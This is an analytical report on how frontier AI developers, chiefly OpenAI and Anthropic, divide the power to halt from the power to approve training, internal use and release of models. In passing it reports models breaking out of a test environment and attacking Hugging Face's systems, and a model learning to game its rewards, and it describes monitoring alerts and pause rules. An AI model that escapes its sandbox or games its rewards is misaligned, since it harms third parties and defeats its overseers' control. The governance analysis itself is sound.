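# Who can stop and who can approve: dividing the power to halt from the power to proceed in frontier AI development

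## The power to stop and the power to approve

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, must decide whether to go ahead when they start training a model, when they let their own staff work with it and when they sell access to it. Choosing to go ahead at any of these points is a proceed decision. A halt is a decision to stop or block the work, temporarily or permanently. A company can give the power to halt and the power to proceed to the same person or to different people.

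Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Thursday. The safety lead has read the test results and thinks the model gives too much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The chief executive has read the same results, thinks the safeguards are good enough, and wants to release it. Whether the model is released on Thursday depends on which rule the company chose beforehand.

Under the simplest rule, the chief executive takes advice and then decides whether to stop or proceed. The safety lead may sit on an advisory body, which can recommend but not block. If the safety lead objects and the chief executive disagrees, the model ships, and if the chief executive is uneasy, the model waits even when the safety lead is content.

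Joint approval means that two or more named people or bodies must all agree before work proceeds. If the safety lead is one of them, the safety lead can keep the model where it is on Thursday by doing nothing. Rocket launches work the same way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how controllers ask every station in turn, and how one "no-go" holds the launch without anyone having to win an argument.

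A company can instead give the safety lead a sole halt power, the power to stop work without anyone else's agreement, while only the chief executive can approve. If the chief executive approves a release and the safety lead halts it, the model does not ship, just as under joint approval. The difference is that the safety lead has to act to stop the release. If the safety lead is on leave or hasn't been told that the date has moved, the release goes ahead, whereas joint approval would have blocked it.

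Finally, work can go ahead by default, with only a senior executive able to stop it. A scheduled model release needs no sign-off and goes ahead unless that executive steps in. The safety lead can only try to persuade the executive, and if that executive is the chief executive, persuasion has already failed.

| Arrangement | Who can approve | Who can halt | If nobody decides | The model on Thursday |
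|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive decides on advice | Chief executive | Chief executive | It waits | Ships |
| Joint approval | Chief executive and safety lead together | Either, by not signing | It waits | Waits |
| Sole halt power | Chief executive | Safety lead alone, or the chief executive | It waits for the chief executive, but not for the safety lead | Does not ship |
| Work proceeds by default | Nobody needs to | One senior executive | It goes ahead | Ships, unless that executive objects |

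Suppose the chief executive and the safety lead can each say yes, say no or say nothing, which makes nine combinations. The model ships in one of the nine under joint approval, in two under a sole halt power, in three if the chief executive decides alone, and in six if work proceeds by default and the chief executive can stop it. These counts show where the arrangements differ, but they are not probabilities, because the combinations are far from equally likely. Joint approval and a sole halt power differ in only one combination, where the chief executive says yes and the safety lead says nothing. The first and last rows of the table differ only when the chief executive says nothing. In a company that makes hundreds of such decisions, most of them small, silence is probably the most common response.

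### Where the question comes up

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to proceed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve. Nine of them use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless the company adds new protections. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Some thresholds apply at release and others earlier. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and also during development for a model at its "Critical" level.

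A threshold sets when a company must decide whether to continue, but not who decides. Companies can be more precise about who approves than about who stops. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that named executive officers at Microsoft give final approval for deployment, while the company's promise to pause reads only "we will pause".

The question comes up at five points in a model's life.

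- Starting a run. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, chief executive Dario Amodei explains that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident lay behind the delay.
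- Continuing past a checkpoint. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and each copy is a natural place to look at what they have and decide whether to carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic went backwards instead. Its staff saw a model learning to game its rewards, threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, as the company recounts in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
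- Internal use. A model can do a great deal inside a company before any customer sees it, including work on its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.
- Release, as in the example.
- Withdrawal. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found no frontier developer's framework that provides for halting a model already running. That may be a little strong as history, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, now replaced, that promised to withdraw a deployed model if the company could not protect it adequately.

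A company need not use the same arrangement at all five. It could require two signatures to start a large run, let any team use the finished model internally by default, and leave release to the chief executive. Release is not always the most important decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it the last of potentially hundreds, and want companies to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable, including decisions to class incidents as minor. If a safety lead's signature is required only at the end, the model may already be finished, a contract signed and a launch date set.

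### Withholding a signature and stopping what is running

"Not signing" and "halting" are different acts in practice, though the table lists both as ways to hold a model back. Withholding a signature leaves things as they are, but someone who stops a running system has to notice the problem, decide in time, and answer for the disruption.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded in the summer of 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The pause interrupted work already under way, while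 the hold delayed the planned run and presumably left some machines idle.

How disruptive a stop is depends heavily on what is running. Stopping training does fairly little damage, because the saved copies let a developer resume near where it left off; Anthropic's rollback set it back three days. Stopping a released model also affects its users. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, three days after one of them had been publicly released. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That order came from outside, but a safety officer who withdrew a model in a hurry could face the same problem, because the available stop may be much broader than anyone wanted.

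Stopping can also cause harm. An escalator that halts without warning can injure its riders, and Perez notes that operators who shut down a process plant too abruptly can cause the leak they were trying to prevent. Perez argues from such cases that a stop involves questions of who has authority to act, on what evidence and in what order, which the phrase "kill switch" hides. An AI company that has handed customer support or security monitoring to a model faces a similar but milder risk if it stops the model abruptly.

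Only halting has these drawbacks, so the power to halt running work is harder to use than the power to refuse approval, even when the same person holds both. The drawbacks are also a reason to decide early. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent it beforehand. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once outsiders have copies, the company can only withdraw its own service.

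### What decides how much a halt power is worth

Two companies can both announce that their safety officer "can stop any model" and mean very different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish stopping from recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns, none of which they count as control. Even a real power to stop varies greatly with the rules around it.

The default determines whether work waits or continues when nobody decides. An escalator keeps running by default. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston and was caught in the steps. Perez writes that riders passed for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button, though any of them could have. The man died ten days later. Hesitation like this delays work if the default is to wait, but lets it continue if the default is to go on.

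Companies can set different defaults for different situations. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Doubt therefore favours a pause, but someone still has to carry it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by giving each one an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. A small clause can also shift the default towards proceeding. If a company counts a safety lead's failure to reply within 48 hours as agreement, it replaces joint approval with a sole power to halt that the lead must use within two days.

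Restart authority is the power to let halted work resume. Suppose the safety lead halts the release on Thursday. If the chief executive can lift the halt on Friday, the safety lead had the power to delay the release by a day. If only the safety lead can lift it, they have a veto for as long as they keep the job. A company can also give restart authority to a different person or group. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single state-backed effort to build human-level AI, would let any worried member of staff trigger a first halt, but would require the technical teams to present a board with an argued case for safety before training resumed.

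Boards can also hold what may be called a reversal right, a higher body's power to overturn an earlier decision to halt or proceed. A board that can lift halts but not undo approvals gives the chief executive a second chance to ship without giving the safety lead a second chance to stop.

Restarting tends to get less attention than stopping. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found seven with binding requirements on stopping, but none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Companies have had to work this out as they went. After its incident, OpenAI went through the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, so one decision to stop led to many decisions to proceed. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a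 month in April 2026. It flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty and let each back in only once someone had fixed it. Anyone who can clear a flag has restart authority, whatever their job title, and Anthropic admits that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been.

The power to halt also depends on who appoints its holder and who can remove them. A chief executive who cannot overrule the safety officer may still be able to replace them with someone who will lift the halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about outside supervisors placed inside AI companies, ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. They want the person who holds the power to halt not to report to the chief executive, and they want each company to publish who holds each power,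 who can override it, and which body must be told of an override.

Their test also applies to a company's own safety officer, who will fail it if the chief executive sets their pay and can end their contract. A company could require the board's consent for a dismissal, or appoint the officer for a fixed term. Without such protection, the officer's power to halt a release is weaker, though probably still worth more than the power to advise. A chief executive can overrule an adviser just by disagreeing, but to override a safety officer's halt they have to dismiss the officer in front of the staff and explain it to the board. A chief executive who only mildly favours the release may well decide to wait.

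## Who can stop and who can approve at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published enough detail to show which of the four arrangements they use. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after taking advice, but a committee of directors can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer approve together. Neither company's safety framework names a person who can stop a training run on their own authority.

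### Advice without a veto at OpenAI

The one-page Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. These decisions include whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so one person can accept a very large risk on the company's behalf. Appendix B does not limit whom the chief executive may designate, so it could be an executive whose job is to launch products.

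The advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests of its dangerous capabilities and send the group a report. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model is over a threshold, the group also gets a report on the ways it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. Its recommendations go to the chief executive, and OpenAI wants them to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

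Under Appendix B, OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster", meaning to block a vote by refusing to end the debate. If its recommendation were required, the group could respond to thin evidence by asking for more laboratory tests, and could hold up a launch by never finishing its review. Launches would then in effect need the group's approval as well as leadership's. The clause also lets a chief executive halt something at once without waiting for a report, which is useful in an emergency. But few people would have expected an advisory body to be able to prevent a halt, so the clause mainly affects launches.

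Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The recommendation that reaches the chief executive may therefore be the judgement of one person, the chair, who needs the chief executive or a designee to reappoint them. A chief executive who overrules the recommendation should expect staff to find out, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

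The group does decide some questions. It approves OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can order deeper tests of a model that may be near the Critical level. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. For example, a small model trained to imitate a larger one will often need no new safety work. If it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, the group can rule that the framework covers it, and the company then has to test it before deployment. The group can therefore slow a launch at the start of the process, but not at the end. Even at the start, a chief executive could argue that leadership can overrule the group, because Appendix B gives leadership *all* final decisions and OpenAI doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

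In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. The document did not change the allocation of power. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for detail on deployment governance, and OpenAI (2026) described the older framework in its announcement as still the foundation of its approach. The main addition is that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU, oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI does not state whether they can block a release.

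### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's directors can overrule the chief executive in two ways. The older is set out in Appendix B, which lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

The other comes from the company's October 2025 restructuring, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions before allowing the change. Under California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated October 27, the nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation (California Attorney General, 2025). The agreements allow the Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures, including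 halting a model's release. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said he expected a "pretty active role" for the committee and found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a corporation in this way.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had already described the committee, which it announced in May 2024, as having authority to delay a release until the company resolved any safety concerns. But OpenAI had granted that authority itself and could presumably have withdrawn it. Since October 2025, it would have to answer to two attorneys general if it did so.

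The board's right to reverse decisions and the committee's power to halt a release have the same effect only in some cases. If the chief executive approves a release against the advisory group's recommendation, either the board or the committee can stop it. If the chief executive holds the model back and the directors think this too cautious, the board can order the release, but the committee cannot, because it only has the power to halt. If the model is already out, the board can still reverse the decision to deploy it, whereas a power to halt a release may not cover a model that customers are already using.

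A committee that misjudges a model when using this power can cause a needless halt but not a wrongful approval, while a board with the right to reverse decisions can cause either.

Another condition requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, considers this the most important of the twenty concessions it counts across the two agreements. The duty would matter most if directors wanted to overturn a cautious decision, since they could not cite lost revenue as a reason. They could still argue that the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, required releasing the model sooner.

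It is also slightly unclear which board holds the reversal right. OpenAI wrote Appendix B before the restructuring, when "the Board" could mean only one body. Today the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) and the corporation each have a board. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, so that board is the more natural holder of the reversal right.

For releases, OpenAI combines two of the four arrangements. The chief executive decides on advice, and a committee of directors has a sole halt power. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but Appendix B doesn't require anyone to tell the committee before a launch that the advisory group objected. The committee could therefore learn of the objection too late to prevent the release.

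### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic divides approval between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the comments, and together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterwards they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust,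 whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The contract review may be useful because it lets the officer object before a signed contract makes refusal harder.

Anthropic's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Neither has a casting vote, and nothing sends the dispute to the board. The strict reading, on which both must agree, fits the wording better. The policy assigns the determination to the chief executive and the officer, and where Anthropic adds further approvers for special cases, it requires their approval "rather than just" that of these two. This suggests that Anthropic regards those two approvals as the ordinary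 minimum. On this reading, approval is joint, and the officer can hold back the model by declining to sign.

But the officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't cover who appoints them, how long they serve, who can dismiss them or whether they report to the chief executive. It is therefore unclear whether the officer would pass the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues set. OpenAI's advisers have no power to block, which settles who wins a disagreement. Anthropic's officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but it is less clear how far that power extends.

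If a chief executive went ahead with a release without the officer's approval, the board would probably hear of it. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and Anthropic has committed to notify the board promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The notice to the board and the outside check would both come after the release, but a chief executive who expects them has some reason to get the officer's approval.

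The timing of Risk Reports creates another uncertainty, because Anthropic does not produce one for each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The policy requires the two-person procedure for Risk Reports but does not mention it for these analyses. For a release between reports, the second approval therefore rests on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions. The word is vague, but the officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so can decide which releases it covers. OpenAI's advisory group can likewise decide which models fall within its remit, but unlike Anthropic's officer, it cannot then refuse to approve one.

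Anthropic needs two more approvals when it relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals. It uses the term marginal risk analysis for the argument that a company's model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If Anthropic uses this analysis as part of its case for going ahead while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits would follow, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This raises the number of required approvers from two to four, and any of them can block the plan.

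OpenAI has a similar provision but requires no extra approvers. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The chief executive makes these decisions, subject to the directors' powers. Anthropic's check is stronger where it applies, because the chief executive cannot satisfy it alone, but it may not apply often. The chief executive and the officer approve the company's reasoning, and they don't need the other two approvals if they conclude that a model is safe enough whatever competitors do.

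In ordinary cases the policy gives neither the board nor the trust the right to reverse a decision, although a board can normally overrule a chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their criticism will therefore usually arrive after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may make this a requirement.

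The officer's personal judgement matters more now than it did under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic was then committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, so an officer who objected could point to the missing safeguard. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 because it did not want to stop alone while less careful companies carried on. Anthropic now has to explain in a Risk Report whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and reasonable people can disagree about that. The lack of any procedure for handling a disagreement is therefore a more serious gap than it would have been a year earlier.

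### Work that has already started

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), the company is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule doesn't name anyone to order the halt, but under Appendix B that decision falls to the chief executive. The chief executive also decides when the standard is good enough for development to restart, because the advisory group reviews changes to the framework but can only recommend them.

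In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when it thought its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level, the company told reporters it was rewriting the document. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and still cited the existing framework.

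OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts comes closest to a sole power to halt running work. OpenAI requires the monitoring that produces these alerts for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. This covers much of the riskiest work, but the rule applies only after an alert, so it gives no authority to a safety researcher who distrusts a run that the monitors haven't flagged.

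OpenAI's announcement also leaves open what happens if the research team is sure an alert is false and the security team is not. The wording implies that they should pause, because they could hardly claim to have settled the matter conclusively. The announcement also doesn't identify who may let the activity resume. OpenAI described all this as its current practice and plans to bring its new safeguards together in the revised framework. Until it does, Appendix B has only a fast-track procedure for emergencies. The advisory group reviews the evidence urgently, and its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response but cannot order one alone.

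Anthropic's policy has no clause on who may stop a running job. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It has also promised to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else. The other is when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of theirs. The company makes these promises as a whole and doesn't name anyone who could carry them out over the chief executive's objection.

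Joint approval may even work against the officer once a run has begun. If the chief executive and the officer disagree before a release, the model isn't approved and has to wait. But if both approved a training run in March and only the officer has doubts in April, the approval stands and training continues. The officer can refuse the next approval, but it could be months before one is needed. Anthropic's engineers can evidently stop a run in practice, as the rollback in February 2026 showed, but the published policy doesn't give them that authority.

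Both companies have looser rules for internal use than for release. OpenAI treats an agent that it uses only internally as a covered deployment if the agent substantially extends what AI can do, so the advisory group reviews it and the chief executive decides. The board's committee can halt a *release*, but that power gives it no obvious way to intervene in internal use. It might have another way, since Bartlett's account of the California deal also includes a right to control safety procedures.

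Anthropic can start using a model internally between Risk Reports. Once it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. The officer may have approved the decision beforehand, but the model can be in use for some weeks before the public and Anthropic's own board receive a written case for its safety.

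### Who can change the rules

A power to stop is less secure if the person it constrains can rewrite it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides. The chief executive could therefore amend Appendix B, unless the board reversed the change. The committee's power to halt releases is better protected because it also rests on the agreements with the attorneys general.

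At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy together, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. To remove the requirement for the officer's signature, the chief executive would apparently need the officer to join in proposing the change, and would certainly need the board's approval. The policy protects that requirement better than it protects the officer from dismissal. Even with these rules, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but one in July reduced the number of people who can check the company's reasoning. Anthropic had previously shared fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The rest see a version with minimal redactions.

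The table shows who can stop and who can approve at each decision point, under OpenAI's 2025 framework and the later agreements, and under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. It uses the strict reading of Anthropic's joint approval. OpenAI's entries for training are based on the general rule that the chief executive makes all final decisions.

| Decision point | OpenAI: who approves | OpenAI: who can stop | Anthropic: who approves | Anthropic: who can stop |
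|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Chief executive | Chief executive; board, by reversal | Chief executive and officer for plans that follow from a Risk Report; officer for other "relevant" decisions | Anyone whose approval is necessary, by withholding it |
| Continuing past a checkpoint | Chief executive | Chief executive; board, by reversal; safety, security and research teams after a critical alert | No fresh approval specified | Nobody named |
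| Internal use | Chief executive, on advice if the framework covers the system | Chief executive; board, by reversal; the three teams after a critical alert | As for starting a run, with published analysis sometimes coming later | Anyone whose approval is necessary, before use begins; nobody named afterwards |
| Release | Chief executive, on advice | Chief executive; Safety and Security Committee alone; board, by reversal | Chief executive and officer; also board and trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Anyone whose approval is necessary, by withholding it |
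| Withdrawal | No approval needed to keep a model available | Chief executive; board, by reversal; the committee's power is unclear | No approval needed between Risk Reports | Nobody named |

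## Other developers' frameworks and what the law requires

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have also published safety frameworks, but these give less detail about who decides than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Microsoft and Meta state the jobs of the people who approve a release. Amazon refers only to "senior leadership", and Google DeepMind and xAI identify nobody. None of the five gives any one person the power to order a halt alone, and neither the European Union's code of practice for AI developers nor the AI safety laws of California and New York require developers to do so.

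### Approval by job title or rank

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's second document, gives the power to approve to executives who manage AI risk. Staff test the company's most advanced models during and after pretraining, after later training, and before deployment. If a model shows signs of a dangerous capability, they study it more deeply and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or below. Staff then write a recommendation, which must argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" responsible for the AI governance programme "will make the final decision".

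These officers can keep a model from release by withholding approval. Microsoft doesn't specify whether they must all agree or whether one is enough, and it sets no limit on who can be a delegate, much as OpenAI's chief executive can designate anyone. Microsoft is less clear about who could stop work already under way. It says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards are sufficient, but it assigns no one in particular to make that finding, order the pause or end it. The executive officers are the most likely candidates, but their stated authority covers only deployment, so a dispute about a training run might go to someone else.

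Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, relies on a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. Before Meta adds safeguards, the two assign the model a risk level, which determines what protections it needs. Once the safeguards are in place, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. A later clause requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

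The two officers therefore act together on the risk level, but either can act alone on the release. If the director wants another month of tests and the Chief AI Officer is satisfied, the Chief AI Officer can approve the release alone, and the model ships. If the director is satisfied and the Chief AI Officer is not, the later clause prevents the release. The Chief AI Officer prevails in both cases, but the director has more influence at the earlier stage, where refusing to rate a model as moderate could hold it up. Meta has no published procedure for such a disagreement.

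In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised Meta's previous framework as letting an unspecified leadership team approve a release, require further testing or halt it. The new version identifies the decision-makers but no longer lists halting as an option, though they can get much the same result by asking for more safeguards.

Meta also has one hold that takes effect automatically. Its staff give models simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If a model's success rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and pauses the planned deployment until staff have run harder, more realistic tests. Nobody has to notice a problem or confront a colleague, so this hold would work even with the director on leave. But it covers only cyberattacks, and once the tests are finished the decision returns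 to the two officers.

Amazon's early 2025 framework is less specific. Its testers report any model that crosses a danger threshold to the senior vice president over the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence that they work "as part of a go/no-go decision". It is unclear whether senior leadership means those three recipients or a different group. If all three must agree, the Chief Security Officer can block a release. If the senior vice president decides after hearing from the others, the executive responsible for building the model also approves its release. Amazon tests models during training but does not promise to stop training a dangerous one, only not to deploy it without adequate safeguards.

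### Frameworks that identify nobody

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (2026) includes an approval step. A model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds goes to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Release therefore waits by default, but outsiders cannot tell who belongs to this function or who can overrule it. The governance section, new in this version, is three sentences long. In it, the company states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not list them. A review on the Frontier Risk Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin.

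Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, listed bodies that could review and approve the company's plans for a model nearing a threshold, such as its AGI Safety Council, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind may well still use these bodies, but its current framework doesn't commit it to do so.

The approval step also doesn't cover a lot of work. For the risk that users misuse a model, the governance function reviews external releases but not internal use. For the risks that a model speeds up AI research or escapes human control, it also reviews high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research. Further training requires adequate security but not this review. After a release, staff send the function any important change to the safety case, the written argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind says this may lead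 to a revised risk assessment or safety case, but doesn't mention withdrawing the model.

The function may also take competitors into account. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. Anthropic requires two extra approvals when such a comparison plays a major role in its decision, but Google DeepMind requires none.

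xAI has a rule for proceeding and a provision for stopping, but nobody to apply either. In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promises to "only proceed" with a model's development, release or use if it finds the risks acceptable. It then lists steps it may take to keep them acceptable, such as limiting some features to trusted users or assessing the model again. Cancelling the release is not on the list, though the rule implies it.

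xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if keeping a model running would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk. This is a weak exception to Perez's finding that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a running model, because xAI reserves the option but doesn't commit to using it. The company assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for critical incidents, but it doesn't state whether a risk owner who sees one can shut the system down or must ask somebody else.

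| Developer | Who approves a release | Who can halt | Do the two differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The same officers, before release; nobody named for the promised pause | Not before release; unclear for work under way |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, or the director with the Chief AI Officer's approval | The Chief AI Officer, by withholding approval; an automatic hold after strong hacking results | Only through the automatic hold |
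| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | "Senior leadership", before release; nobody named for work under way | Not before release |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | The same function, before release; nobody named for work under way | Not before release |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Impossible to tell |

None of these approval procedures mentions the chief executive, who can presumably overrule most of the people involved because they work for the company. Microsoft and Meta promise to protect employees from retaliation for reporting concerns or breaches, but neither extends that promise to an officer who withholds approval. The table therefore probably overstates how far these companies have moved the decision away from the chief executive.

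Four other developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). However, Z.ai, a Chinese company, has an unusual written rule. As the institute described it in 2025, staff must promptly notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The rule gives an outsider the chance to intervene, but it doesn't specify who inside Z.ai can stop the model in the meantime.

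### How outside assessors score these arrangements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

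The study's finding on decision rights agrees with the texts above. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The median score for having an executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk, was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

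The study also suggests that companies could improve their governance by adopting practices already in use at other companies. It constructed a hypothetical company with the best score any real company achieved on each criterion. This company scored 75 percent on governance, 55 percentage points above the median of 20 percent. For risk analysis and evaluation, the gap was 11 points. One explanation the study offers is that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If that is right, companies that don't name a decision-maker can't easily excuse this by saying that nobody knows how to assign a decision.

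These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a strong safety officer but a vague document would score badly, and a company could score well with an excellent document that it ignored. Some of the documents have changed since they were scored. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk might now count as a second risk officer among the twelve, despite working under the Chief AI Officer, but the median would still be zero.

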